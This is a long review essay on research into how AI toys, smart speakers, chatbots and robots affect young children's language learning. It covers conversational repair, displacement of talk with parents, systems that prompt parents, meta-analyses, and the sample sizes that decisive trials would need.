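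Children's interest in the outcome may matter more. The children who designed their own toys with ToyTalk nearly always tried to correct the toy when it went wrong. Dangol and colleagues also saw children repeat themselves, move closer and speak louder before they gave up on a toy. Neither study compared the toys with a human partner, but both suggest that children will work at a conversation with a machine if they want something from it. The review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) reports that some children simplify their language for a chatbot, as they might for a friend who needed a better explanation, but that repeated failures can lead them to reject it altogether.

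Even if it is sensible for a child to let a machine's errors pass, she could have spent that time practising repair. How much this matters depends on how much she talks with people. A child who has hundreds of exchanges a day with her family loses little by ignoring a smart speaker's mistakes.

### Answering a character that listens

Children may also stop talking because they notice that nobody is listening. In programmes such as *Dora the Explorer*, the main character asks viewers a question, pauses for a set time and then gives the same reply whatever they said. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues tested whether it helps if the character responds to what children say.

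Researchers worked with the American broadcaster PBS KIDS on *Elinor Wonders Why*, a science cartoon, and randomly assigned children to one of three versions. In the first, an AI system let Elinor ask questions and reply to the child's answers. In the second, she asked the same questions but gave stock replies after a fixed pause. The third was the ordinary broadcast, without questions.

*Analyzing Children’s Verbal Engagement with a Conversational Agent* found that children who watched a responsive version of Elinor became more likely to answer her as the episode went on, while those who got stock replies became less likely to. The responsive version also led children to talk more and better overall.

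The effect on science learning was smaller. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers report that children answered 63% of the test questions correctly after the responsive version, 61% after the one with stock replies and 56% after the broadcast. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the questions, which fits the finding that recorded prompts helped preschoolers about as much as live ones. Responsive replies seem to keep children talking more, which matters if the aim is speaking practice.

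Timing may explain part of this effect. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Carter and colleagues with *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*. In the original programme, Mickey asks a question, waits ten seconds and then praises the viewer, and children answered 35% of his questions. When a hidden operator triggered the praise as soon as the child finished speaking, they answered 73%. A toy like Gabbo, which talked over children, could therefore discourage them even if its replies made sense.

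*Comparing Children's Verbal Engagement with an Interactive Media Character and a Human*, a conference poster from April 2026, reports on 77 children aged four to seven who were asked questions during a video by either an AI character or a person watching with them. Children who talked to the AI gave shorter answers than those who talked to a person. They also used a slightly narrower range of words, though this difference was only marginally significant. Both groups answered equally often, and their answers were equally accurate and relevant.

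Children also gave shorter answers to Xu's smart speaker than to an adult, so the pattern isn't limited to one machine. The finding that children answered as often and as accurately is less certain, because a study of 77 children could easily miss a moderate difference. The poster's abstract gives no figure for how much shorter the answers were, so it's hard to judge how much practice a child would lose.

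### Teaching children to say "bungo"

Many parents worry that children will start talking to people the way they talk to Alexa. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested this by teaching children a made-up habit. In the study, 22 children aged five to ten chatted on a tablet with an animated character that a hidden researcher controlled. The character told them that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that they could say "bungo" to speed it up. Fourteen children did so the first time it slowed down, and the rest needed one to three reminders.

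The children then talked to a second character, a parent and a researcher they didn't know, in that order. Each slowed down at some point without mentioning the word. Parents repeated the test at home, usually within a day.

| Partner | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent, in the lab | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

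The children could carry a phrase over from a machine to a person, but they used it differently. They said "bungo" to the characters matter-of-factly and went on with the conversation, while 11 of the 13 said it playfully to their parents. One girl laughed and told her mother "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying the word. One boy began speaking slowly, and when his mother said "bungo", he thanked her for the reminder in the character's words. Several parents called it an inside joke.

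Most children waited politely for the stranger to finish, although some stared or tried not to laugh. This suggests that they considered who they were talking to. Hiniker and colleagues point out that even two-year-olds explain themselves differently to a parent and to a stranger. However, the children always met the researcher after the other partners, so some may have tired of the game. The later use at home makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

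The experiment is weak evidence that machines change how children talk. The parents were imitating the machine, only minutes after the child had learned how to respond to it, and six children remarked on how odd this was. Parents don't normally start speaking very slowly all of a sudden, so a child would have no reason to say "bungo" to them. The results from home cover about a day and rely on parents' emails. Children also pick up catchphrases from relatives and television, and without a group who learned "bungo" from a person or a cartoon, the study can't show that they pick them up more readily from a machine.

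The study by Hiniker and colleagues doesn't show that parents can stop worrying about Alexa making their children bossier, though University of Washington (2021) presented it as reassurance for them. Saying "bungo" to one's mother as a joke isn't bossy, and the researchers didn't measure whether the children gave more orders or said "please" less often. A habit formed over two years of saying "Alexa, play my song" might also be harder to notice and switch off than a funny word from a single afternoon.

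### Does politeness to a machine carry over?

Some voice assistants now praise children for saying "please", in response to complaints that the devices accept rude requests. The evidence that this helps comes from very small studies. In 2018, Bonfert and colleagues compared an assistant that refused rude requests with one that accepted them, and found that people spoke more politely to the one that refused. But the participants were university students, and they may have said "please" only to get an answer. The researchers did not measure how they spoke to other people.

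In Mandagere's 2020 study, children aged 5 to 13 in five families used an assistant that praised polite requests. Parents reported that the children spoke more politely than before. But the parents knew the study was about manners, so they may have noticed "please" more often or reminded their children to say it. Without a comparison group, the study cannot separate the effect of the praise from that of the parents' attention.

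The children in the bungo experiment seemed to know that a character on a tablet, a mother and a stranger call for different ways of talking. A device that rewards politeness may make this distinction harder for a younger child to learn, though this is speculation.

To find out whether habits carry over from machines to people, researchers could randomly give some families a voice assistant or AI toy, ask others to wait, and record the children talking to relatives and classmates over several months. Politeness is the easiest habit to count, but tracking how children repair misunderstandings would be more useful for studying language learning. For example, if a girl doesn't correct her toy when it mishears "perhaps" as "hat", researchers could check whether she still corrects her grandmother for the same mistake.

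## Whether AI replaces or adds to talk with parents

Displacement happens when time spent with a device replaces talk with people. A girl with a talking toy may correct her grandmother's misunderstandings as readily as before, but still lose out because the two of them talk less. How much displacement matters depends on what the child would otherwise have been doing.

### One toy, two children

The argument comes down to a calculation:

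net effect = time with the machine × (learning per hour with the machine − learning per hour in the activity it replaces)

Suppose, for illustration, that a child learns two new words an hour from talking to an AI toy, three from talking with a parent, and half a word from playing alone. Ana and Ben, both four, each talk to the toy for half an hour a day. Ana talks to it while her father is on work calls, when she would otherwise play alone, and Ben talks to it while his mother cooks, when the two of them used to chat.

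Ana: 3.5 × (2 − 0.5) ≈ +5 words a week

Ben: 3.5 × (2 − 3) = −3.5 words a week

The same toy helps Ana and harms Ben. Most children are probably somewhere in between. If *p* is the share of toy time that would have been conversation with a parent, the toy makes no difference when:

2 = 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6

At these rates, the toy helps as long as less than 60% of the time children spend with it would otherwise have been spent in conversation. If they learned only one word an hour from it, the limit would fall to 20%.

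Trials that compare an AI with parents help to estimate the rates, but they can't show *p*, because the researchers decide what the comparison group does. Surveys of solitary use don't show it either. *Features of digital media which influence social interactions between adults and children*, by Mathers, Kolancali and colleagues, cites a finding that 29% of preschool children in England typically use apps alone, but Ben, the child who loses by using his toy, also uses it alone.

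The calculation also leaves out how a toy affects family conversation during the rest of the day. A toy can give a family something to talk about, as when one girl used the ELLA robot's word "gumption" during a bedtime story. But a child who has already told a toy about nursery may not feel like telling a parent. New words are also only one outcome. Children leave more misunderstandings uncorrected when they talk with a machine, so the same half-hour could add to a child's vocabulary but reduce her practice in explaining herself.

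### What recordings of screen time show

The closest direct evidence on whether technology replaces talk with parents is about screens, not AI. *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (Brushe, Haag and colleagues, 2024) studied 220 Australian families. Each child wore a LENA recorder for a 16-hour day at 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. The software counted adult words, the child's vocalisations and conversational turns, and flagged electronic noise. Researchers then listened to the flagged stretches to separate screen audio, such as cartoons, from other noise, such as a microwave.

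Average screen time rose from 88 minutes a day at 12 months to 172 at 36 months. At 36 months, each extra minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer child vocalisations and 1.1 fewer conversational turns, after adjustment for factors such as the child's age, the mother's education and the number of other children at home. The researchers calculate that a three-year-old with average screen time could be missing 194 turns a day, while the three-year-olds in the study averaged 734.

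The unadjusted results for turns look quite different:

| Age | Average turns a day | Change per extra minute of screen time, unadjusted | Change per extra minute of screen time, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 369 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 18 months | 541 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 24 months | 709 | −0.02 | −0.4 |
| 30 months | 750 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 36 months | 734 | +0.2 | −1.1 |

At 36 months, the adjustment turns a slight, uncertain increase into the largest decrease in the table, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

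A rough check suggests that 1.1 lost turns per minute of screen time is too high. Children averaged 734 turns in 16 hours, which is about 0.8 a minute, or one a minute if they slept for four of those hours. Even if the family stopped talking entirely while the screen was on, the child would lose only about one turn a minute, unless the screen replaced unusually talkative times or left the child quieter afterwards. The 95% interval is 0.8 to 1.4, which fits a family that stops talking in front of the television better than one that talks half as much as usual.

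The way the adjusted model handles age may explain this. It appears to assume that turns increase steadily as children get older, but turns levelled off after 24 months while screen time kept rising. The gap between predicted and actual turns could then look like an effect of screens.

Other causes could also produce the link between screen time and less talk. For example, a migraine may lead a father to put on a cartoon and say little all afternoon. The researchers adjusted for parents' psychological distress, but a questionnaire every six months misses a single bad day. A child who says little may also get more screen time because his parents find it hard to keep him entertained. The study may also have undercounted screen time, because an audio recorder can't detect a tablet with the sound off.

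Comparing the same child on different days removes some of these problems. Brushe and colleagues summarise a 2009 study that did this with 329 children aged 2 to 48 months. On days when a child heard a lot of television, the child's vocalisations were about 0.3 SD lower than on days with little television, and conversational turns were about 0.2 SD lower. Each additional hour of audible television went with 770 fewer adult words. This comparison rules out explanations based on lasting differences between families, such as the mother's education, but not those based on day-to-day changes, such as a parent being ill.

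Taken together, the two studies make it likely that screens displace some conversation, though probably less than the figure for three-year-olds suggests.

### What the lost talk might cost

Brushe and colleagues (2025) estimated that four-year-olds would average 100.0 on a language test with an SD of 15 if they had all stayed at the 25th percentile for conversational turns, and 102.2 if they had all stayed at the median. At age four, those levels differ by 259 turns a day, so each additional 100 turns a day corresponds to very roughly 0.8 points.

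If a toy takes up half an hour of an ordinary day, a family at the median loses about 22 conversational turns, or 0.2 points. If it replaces half an hour of lively talk over a picture book, at five turns a minute, the family loses 150 turns, or about 1.3 points. These point losses apply only if the toy keeps replacing talk for years, because the estimates describe conversation from six months to age four. Neither loss would be noticeable in one child, but the second is nearly seven times the first, so the effect depends mainly on which half-hour the toy replaces.

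AI toys may displace more or less talk with parents than television does. A child watching a cartoon is free to comment to whoever is nearby, while a toy that asks her questions has her talking to it instead. But a soft toy has no screen to hold her gaze, and she can play with it and a parent at the same time. In *Dyadic Interactions, Communication and Regulation Skills*, toddlers and caregivers in Buenos Aires interacted more during five minutes with traditional toys than during five with a mobile phone. A talking soft toy has features of both, so this result doesn't show which its effect would resemble.

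### Before and after a machine arrives

Day-long recordings of families before and after they get an AI toy or voice assistant would measure far more directly how much AI replaces talk with parents. No one seems to have published such a study yet. Researchers would have to separate the device's voice from the adults' voices, but they could use the device's log of when it spoke.

The study closest to this question, described in *Data from: Social robots as conversational catalysts* (2025), followed 71 parent-child pairs who read with a robot at home over six sessions, with assessments before and after. The robot only listened in one group, joined in with a fixed strategy in another, and switched between strategies in the third. Parents and children had better conversations when the robot took an active part. Families in which the parent was not a native English speaker benefited more from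 the robot that switched strategies, while those with native-speaking parents benefited more from the fixed one. Conversations were also longer with an active robot, according to MIT Media Lab's *Personal Robots research on front cover of Science Robotics March 2025 issue*.

This is good evidence that a machine can increase talk between a parent and child during a shared activity. It can't show whether the robot displaced talk, because every family had a robot and the researchers measured only the reading sessions. If a family talked ten minutes more while reading but ten minutes less at dinner, the study would record a gain.

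### Questions for the whole family

One way to limit displacement is to include the parent in the conversation. Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rosita Reads With My Family*, developed an agent for Latino families that reads e-books in Spanish and English. The agent, Rosita, asks some questions of the child and others of the whole family. After asking what a character ate, for instance, it might ask the family what Grandma cooks at New Year. Rosita can't supply the answer, so the child has to get it from someone who knows.

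*A Family-oriented Bilingual Conversational Agent for Co-reading* describes the first test, with 18 parent-child pairs from Hispanic communities. Children talked readily to Rosita, and parents got involved in the reading. Parents took different roles for the two kinds of question, although the researchers gave them very little instruction. This suggests that the wording of a question can be enough to get a parent to take part.

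In *A Home Study of Parent-Child Co-Reading with a Bilingual Conversational Agent*, He, Levine and colleagues then studied Rosita in families' homes. According to *Bilingual Conversational Agents for Parent-Child Shared Reading*, a project page by one of the researchers, families talked about how the two languages relate. A mother might point out, for example, that *familia* and "family" are nearly the same word. The researcher also credits the combination of child and family questions with helping children's bilingual development. To isolate the effect of the family questions, researchers would need to compare these families with others who had the same e-books but only the child questions.

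The evidence that such prompts affect parents' talk is stronger than the evidence that they affect children's learning. Mathers and colleagues at the University of Oxford pooled 15 experiments with 627 parent-child pairs, in which the children were aged two to seven. Each experiment tested a feature of an app or e-book, such as built-in questions, a dictionary or automatic narration.

| Outcome | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval |
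|---|---|---|
| Parents' language during use | 1.10 | 0.27 to 1.94 |
| Children's language during use | 0.40 | −0.31 to 1.11 |
| Later outcomes, mostly tests of children's language | 0.30 | −0.29 to 0.88 |

Parents' talk clearly improved in quantity or quality, but the effects on children could be anything from slightly negative to large. Conversation prompts in e-books were the most reliable feature, with an effect of 0.84 SD on parent-child interaction. Commercially developed products, which are the ones most families use, had no clear effect (0.10).

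The experiments usually compared an e-book that had the feature with the same e-book without it. Parents tend to ask fewer questions and use fewer new words with digital media than with traditional books and games, so a prompt may only offset this reduction. The experiments date from before 2023, and none tested an LLM that could reply to what the family said.

One experiment in the review resembles the cases of Ana and Ben. Korat and Shneor gave preschoolers an e-book with or without a built-in dictionary, to read alone or with their mothers. Children with both the dictionary and their mother learned the most words, followed by those with only the dictionary, those with only their mother, and those with neither. For learning the words in one book, the dictionary helped more than the mother did, but children with the dictionary still learned more when their mother read with them.

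A larger trial found a similar advantage for combining a parent with a robot. Zeng, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *We are stronger together*, randomly assigned 203 Chinese kindergarteners, just over five years old on average, to one of four groups. In three groups, a parent, a robot, or both together used dialogic reading, which involves asking the child questions. In the fourth, a parent read without the questions. Over four weeks, the children heard storybooks designed to teach mathematical language, such as "half" and "fewer".

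The children who read with both a parent and the robot improved most in mathematical language and numeracy, and they kept these gains at a later test. Those who read with the robot alone improved less in mathematical language and did not improve in numeracy.

In the combined condition, however, a research assistant operated the robot by remote control, so each child had two people and a robot. The assistant could fit the robot's remarks around the parent's. An AI toy has to do this without an operator, and Gabbo couldn't even distinguish parents' voices from children's. The trial supports keeping parents in the conversation, but it doesn't show that a robot on sale today could join in as well as the operated one did.

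### Helping the parent find something to say

Other systems leave the talking to the parent and suggest what to say. *Captivate! Contextual Language Guidance for Parent-Child Interaction* (Kwon, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for immigrant parents in South Korea, many of whom worry about speaking Korean to their children. Three smartphones on tripods film the parent and child at play. Software estimates which toy each of them is looking at and detects when the parent names one. A tablet then shows six cards with short phrases about those toys, such as "the dog barks".

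The system gives each toy a weight for how much attention it is getting. When someone looks at a toy or the parent names it, the software adds a fixed amount to that toy's weight, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose the bus has a weight of 0.5, the dog 0.3 and the ball 0.2, so that the tablet shows three bus cards, two dog cards and one ball card. The child looks at the dog, and the software adds 0.5:

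dog = (0.3 + 0.5) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.53

bus = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.33

ball = 0.2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.13

The tablet now shows three dog cards, two bus cards and one ball card. This is a machine version of joint attention, and it addresses a weakness of toys that work only from a transcript. The card selection worked fairly well. In 84% of the minutes the researchers checked, at least one card matched the toy that had most of the pair's attention.

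Seven mothers with children aged 19 to 47 months played for half an hour with the tablet and half an hour with paper cards that had the same phrases. With the tablet, mothers responded 38.3% more often to what their child was attending to or trying to communicate. They said only 8% more words in total, so the main change was in what they talked about.

The 38.3% figure is fragile because two of the seven mothers had very large increases and one had a moderate decrease. Play with the paper cards may also have gone worse than ordinary play. One mother worked through the cards in order and kept returning to the fish after her daughter had lost interest in it. Another searched for a fish card for more than ten seconds, and by then her child had moved on. The study had no session of ordinary play without any cards, so it can't show whether the tablet improved on what these mothers would normally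 do.

The tablet was meant to encourage immigrant parents to talk, but it could also make them more self-conscious about talking. It was sometimes slow to react when a child switched toys, and some mothers blamed their own Korean pronunciation for the delay.

In *Evaluating the Usability of a Conversational Agent to Enhance Parent-Child Shared Reading*, Leech, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave parents prompts by voice instead of on cards. Their app first taught 20 parents of three- to five-year-olds about interactive reading. Then, while parent and child read a printed book, an agent suggested topics beyond the page, such as the child's own experiences. Parents and children talked nearly twice as much with the agent as without it, and they still talked a lot when using it about a month later. Parents usually expanded on the agent's prompts instead of repeating them, which drew more replies from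 the children.

If the agent teaches parents a habit, they should also talk more to their children on evenings when it is switched off. That would be more valuable than a lot of talk while the agent is running, because the family would no longer need the app.

LLMs can tailor suggestions to a conversation on any subject. *PACEE* (2025) describes an assistant that helps parents talk about feelings with children aged three to six. In a test with 16 parent-child pairs, it led to deeper discussions of emotions than a simpler LLM assistant did.

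Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI to the Moment*, studied how parents use this kind of help during a conversation. Their system, COMPASS, transcribes what the parent and child say. It can also suggest a sentence, comment on the parent's approach, summarise the discussion, show a picture or speak directly to the child. Parents turn each function on or off with a click. In the laboratory, 21 parents used it while talking with their six- to eight-year-olds about subjects such as a quarrel with a friend.

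Parents changed the settings as the conversation developed, depending on factors such as how strong the child's emotions were and what the parents wanted to achieve. Over time they tended to treat the AI more as a partner. A fixed design would therefore suit few families for long. But Mei and colleagues built COMPASS to study parents' choices, not to test whether the children talked more or learned anything.

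COMPASS also updates its written suggestions only every 30 seconds. In that time, a child may move from the quarrel to her friend's new puppy, and a parent who is reading the screen may miss the change. In the interviews that shaped the design, one parent asked for sentences that parents "could read aloud directly". These could help a parent who is stuck, but if the parent reads out one after another, the child hears the AI's replies instead of the parent's own.

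## Reviews of the research and the weaknesses the studies share

Most of the trials in which children learned language with a machine had about 50 children or fewer in each group, too few to estimate the effect precisely. A meta-analysis makes the estimate more precise by averaging the results of many studies, but that average describes only the people who took part, and few of them seem to have been young children.

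### Averages that come mostly from older learners

*Hype or hope?* (Wang, Bibauw and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 studies in which 4,544 people practised a second language with chatbots, robots or characters in virtual worlds. The average effect was 0.61 SD (95% interval 0.48 to 0.74). Teenagers gained the most (1.05), followed by adults (0.54) and children (0.49).

A gain of half a standard deviation would be useful for a child, but the figure is a poor guide to how much a three-year-old learning to speak would gain. These children were learning a second language, and the category "children" includes ten-year-olds who read well as well as preschoolers.

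Earlier averages were almost the same. Bibauw, Van den Noortgate and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue systems for language learning*, got 0.58 from 17 studies. Hou and Min's 2025 meta-analysis, which Wang and colleagues set out to update, found 0.61 from 16 studies of speaking practice, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.89. This agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be, because all three teams searched much the same literature and probably counted some of the same studies.

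Eleven of Hou and Min's studies took place in higher education and five in schools. Fifteen of the 16 had fewer than 60 learners and the largest had 73, so the five school studies had at most 309 learners in total, some of whom may have been teenagers. The effect was similar in schools and universities, but with only five school studies, a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

A small group's results can also have little effect on an average. If one in 20 of the pooled learners were a preschooler and the preschoolers learned nothing, the other learners would need to gain only 0.64 SD for the average to stay at 0.61.

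Saarela, Gunasekara and Kumarage (2026), in *Can generative AI really improve language learning?*, summarise their meta-analysis of 175 effects from 51 studies of generative AI. They call the gains in second and foreign languages large but give no average or breakdown by age. They also caution that most of the studies were short and that many focused on writing, a skill four-year-olds don't yet have.

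Some of the effects reported for university students are very large. *Effect of Generative AI on Undergraduates' Learning Outcomes*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports an average effect of 2.3 SD on language skills. This would mean that the average student with AI scores higher than about 99% of students without it, which is hard to believe for any teaching method. Zuo, Li and Zhang provide a more plausible benchmark for younger learners. They combined 30 studies of all kinds of digital technology in early childhood and primary education and found an average effect on language of 0.24 SD.

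Preschoolers probably gain less from a chatbot than students do. A student who learns that the Spanish for "boat" is *barco* already knows what a boat is, how to ask for a repetition and how to wait for a turn, whereas a three-year-old is learning all of this at once. Speech recognition also makes far more mistakes with three-year-olds than with students.

Hou and Min found a large effect for systems that combined speech with text or other visual support, but only a small one for systems that used speech alone. Students can read the text, but a plush toy usually has only a voice, and adding a screen of text would not help a child who can't read.

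### Reviews of younger children

Reviews that focus on young children rarely report an average effect. *Application of artificial intelligence robot-assisted teaching in early childhood language education* (2025) covers 14 studies of robots with children up to the age of six. It reports gains in vocabulary, spoken expression and attention, but gives no pooled effect size, so it doesn't show how large the gains were on average. It also notes that most of the studies were small and short.

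*Applications of generative AI in early childhood education* (Zhang, Halili and Zainuddin, 2026) reviews 29 studies from December 2022 to July 2025, on language and other subjects. Nine involved only adults, such as teachers or parents. The other 20 had about 600 children in total, counting one child per family. Eleven of these had 20 children or fewer, and the largest had 119.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the benefits consistently depended on an adult's active involvement. That fits the evidence on reading with both a parent and a robot. But parents took part in many of the studies, so researchers had less chance to see what children learn when nobody helps them.

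In March 2026, researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia published a review in *Pediatrics* that covers children from birth to adolescence. They conclude that interactive AI storytelling can support language development and vocabulary in children up to age five. They also warn that children this young may have trouble telling an AI from a person, and advise families to put human interaction first and look at AI content together.

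The advice is sensible, but it includes no estimate of how much language a child might gain. According to The Inquirer's *AI is reshaping childhood*, the review draws on 55 works, nearly three dozen of them peer-reviewed studies. The rest include news articles, blog posts and proposed laws. Robert Grundmeier, the lead author, told the newspaper there is not yet much rigorous research on the subject.

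### Robots with a teacher and robots alone

de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, offer the most detailed averages for robots. They collected 146 studies of learners of all ages, in languages, mathematics and other subjects. Of these, 78 compared a robot with something else, and the result depended heavily on what that was:

| What learners without the robot had | Average advantage of the robot (SD) |
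|---|---|
| No teaching | 0.75 |
| A tablet, computer or virtual robot | 0.20 |
| A human teacher, while the robot group had a robot and a human | 0.88 |
| A human teacher, while the robot group had only a robot | −0.06 |

The small advantage over tablets varied between studies. *Individual Differences in Children's (Language) Learning Skills*, an earlier study of vocabulary lessons, also called the evidence on this point inconclusive.

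de Winter and colleagues conclude that robots are ineffective as replacements for teachers. The last row of the table supports a more generous reading. A difference of −0.06 from a human teacher means that learners with only a robot did nearly as well as those with a teacher. There were 27 such comparisons with an SD of 0.40, so the 95% interval for the average runs from about −0.22 to 0.10.

The average mixes ages and subjects, and drilling a list of words is much easier for a robot than talking with a three-year-old about her day, so the result doesn't show that a toy could replace a nursery teacher. The 0.88 figure also needs caution, because learners who had both a human and a robot may have received more attention or practice than those with only a teacher.

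The researchers found no link between learners' average age and the robot's advantage (a correlation of −0.05), whereas Wang and colleagues found that age mattered for second-language practice. The robot result is a reason not to treat young children as a special case. However, researchers normally design a lesson for the age they are teaching. A robot that teaches five-year-olds the names of animals may have the same effect as one that teaches adults grammar, but neither result shows how well the lesson would work for the other age group.

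### Short studies and narrow tests

Many studies of children and AI last a single session. In *Lilo* (2026), for example, Israeli children practised communicating in Hebrew with characters run by an LLM. Afterwards the researchers measured the children's confidence and whether they thought the practice would help, but not how they communicated with their friends. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* found that most of the studies it reviewed were short or had only one session.

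*Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026) describes six days of practice with no assessment before or after, so it gives little evidence of whether the pupils' English improved. A member of the research team was also present to give technical help and encouragement. Several pupils said they would rather use the chatbot privately at home, where they might practise more freely or give up sooner.

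Novelty is another problem with studying first meetings. The children the Cambridge researchers filmed had never met Gabbo before, and a child may listen closely to a talking toy at first but lose interest within days. If novelty explained most of the learning in these studies, longer programmes should have smaller effects.

Longer programmes seem to have larger effects. *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies, reports an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations for programmes lasting less than a week and 1.01 for those lasting 10 to 15 weeks. Single-session studies may therefore underestimate how much AI can teach. But the longer programmes may also have had better materials or more motivated learners, and the analysis covers students in general, not preschoolers.

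Narrow tests probably make the effects look larger. Antony and colleagues, for instance, tested children on the four words the ELLA robot had taught them. Wang and colleagues found that effects were about 2.5 times as large when the test and the practice took the same form, such as speaking, as when they didn't. A learner who has practised answering aloud may do much worse on a written test of the same language.

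Narrow tests can reasonably be defended, because a robot that can't teach four chosen words is unlikely to improve a child's language more broadly. A good trial would therefore use both kinds of test, a narrow one to check whether children learned the words they were taught and a broad one to check whether their language improved overall.

Few studies test children again later. Wang's trial of the Zebra AI app, for example, had no follow-up after its 12 weeks. In the pooled second-language studies, effects were larger on delayed tests (0.92) than on immediate ones (0.58). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefits last.

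That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that people kept improving after they stopped. The two averages may come from different studies, and a team that arranges a second test may also have run a longer or better programme. It would be more useful to compare the same children's scores immediately after the programme and some months later.

### Children and languages missing from the studies

Xu and colleagues tested their smart speaker mainly with middle-class families, many of them connected to a university. Cheng and colleagues, who worked with less well-off families in Beijing, found that their chatbot helped comprehension mainly in children whose language skills were already good.

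A trial's average effect depends on which children take part. If a chatbot improved comprehension by 0.6 SD in children with strong language and not at all in those with weak language, a trial with equal numbers of both would find an average effect of 0.3 SD. A trial in a university town, with nine strong speakers for every weak one, would find 0.54 SD. The parents of a child with weak language could not tell from either average that the chatbot was unlikely to help.

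Children under three are almost absent from the research on generative AI. The youngest children in the review by Zhang, Halili and Zainuddin were three, and *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* describes a significant gap at ages two to six. Toddlers are hard to test because many can't answer questions or sit through a session, and Tsuji and colleagues got no usable data from nearly half of the toddlers they tested. But this is the age when children's vocabulary grows fastest and when there is most theoretical reason to doubt that a machine can replace a person.

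The evidence also comes from few languages. The United States contributed to 14 of the 29 studies in the same review, and China to 13, with some studies involving both. Neither English nor Mandarin has many word endings. A child learning Turkish has to master long strings of them, so a toy that recognizes the start of each word but not the end would miss much of the grammar. Good results in English don't show how well the same toy would teach Turkish.

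### Operators, scripts and developers

In some studies, such as Kory-Westlund and Breazeal's ten-week programme, a person did part of the machine's work. This limitation matters less now that the ELLA robot and other recent systems run without an operator. Researchers can also use the older results as a benchmark for fully automatic robots.

In other studies, the adult had to behave like the machine. Xu's experimenters, for example, followed the smart speaker's script. The finding that the adult and the speaker did equally well was also imprecise, and the two papers that report it probably include many of the same children.

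Many teams test machines that they have built. *Let robots tell stories*, by Wang, Law and Yeung, compared the team's own robot, Joey, with a tablet and a human instructor. Antony and colleagues built ELLA and tested it without a control group. Testing one's own machine can bias the results even when the researchers are honest, because a team may put much more work into its robot's stories than into the tablet version, and children may learn more from the robot for that reason.

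de Winter and colleagues looked for signs of such enthusiasm by having an LLM rate how positively each paper described its robot. More positive papers tended to report larger effects (a correlation of 0.47). This alone isn't evidence of bias, because researchers who get good results have good reason to sound pleased. But the authors of one Japanese paper wrote that their robot was as effective as a human teacher, although the group with the robot had scored 0.85 SD lower.

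Effects were also smaller in European studies (0.17) than in studies from elsewhere (0.53), even after de Winter and colleagues accounted for the type of comparison. Differences in reporting, in the robots or in the learners could explain the gap.

Developers who test their own technology sometimes report disappointing results. The L2TOR researchers tested robot lessons they had designed themselves, and reported that children learned no more with a robot and a tablet than with a tablet alone. They had published their plans before the study, but independent teams would still be better placed to choose what the robot is compared with.

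### Models replaced before the results appear

Research on AI goes out of date quickly. Hou and Min searched for studies until May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, and published in 2025. de Winter and colleagues searched until September 2024 and published in March 2026. Li and colleagues tested children's responses to misunderstandings with GPT-4, which companies have since replaced with more capable models.

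Older results, especially those from scripted agents, may therefore understate what current agents can do. Better speech recognition could help young children in particular.

The pooled evidence gives only weak support for this hope so far. In the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, LLM chatbots had an average effect of 0.64 SD, compared with 0.61 overall, and the type of technology made no significant difference. One explanation is that older learners could already get useful practice from a simple program, for example by ordering a meal from a scripted waiter. A four-year-old is more likely to want to talk about something the script doesn't cover.

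A better model doesn't fix every problem with a product. A toy may still interrupt the child or be unable to see what the child is holding.

### How large a decisive trial would have to be

Suppose researchers want to show that an AI reading partner teaches as well as an adult. They first have to decide how small a difference they are willing to ignore. A common way to test for equality is to calculate a 90% interval for the difference between the groups and check that all of it lies within the chosen limit. For a limit of 0.2 SD and an 80% chance of success when the two partners are truly equal, the number of children per group is:

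*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 428

The 1.645 sets the width of the interval. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance that the estimate will stray too far in the machine's favour and a 10% chance that it will stray too far in the adult's, leaving an 80% chance that it will do neither. The trial would therefore need about 430 children per group, or 860 altogether, which is more than the total number of children in the 20 studies of generative AI that Zhang, Halili and Zainuddin found.

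The same formula gives the smallest difference that past trials had an 80% chance of ruling out, assuming equal partners, groups of similar size and no adjustment for earlier scores:

| Trial | Children per group | Difference it could rule out (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical stories with an LLM or a person (*Mathemyths*) | about 18 | 1.0 |
| Joey, a tablet or a human instructor | about 27 | 0.8 |
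| Xu's smart speaker or an adult | about 32 | 0.7 |
| An LLM e-book or a parent | about 33 | 0.7 |
| Cheng's chatbot or a person, with dialogic reading | about 37 | 0.7 |
| Zhou's chatbot or a trainee teacher | about 42 | 0.6 |
| A decisive trial | about 430 | 0.2 |

Even the largest of these trials could rule out only a difference between machine and adult about as large as the entire benefit of dialogic reading with parents for children's spoken vocabulary (0.59 SD). A machine could therefore provide almost none of that benefit without the trial showing a clear difference from the adult.

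A trial needs fewer children if researchers test them beforehand. If age and earlier vocabulary explain 42% of the variation in final scores, the trial needs only 58% as many children, or about 250 per group. Xu and colleagues achieved roughly this by adjusting for such differences, so a trial with their design could be smaller.

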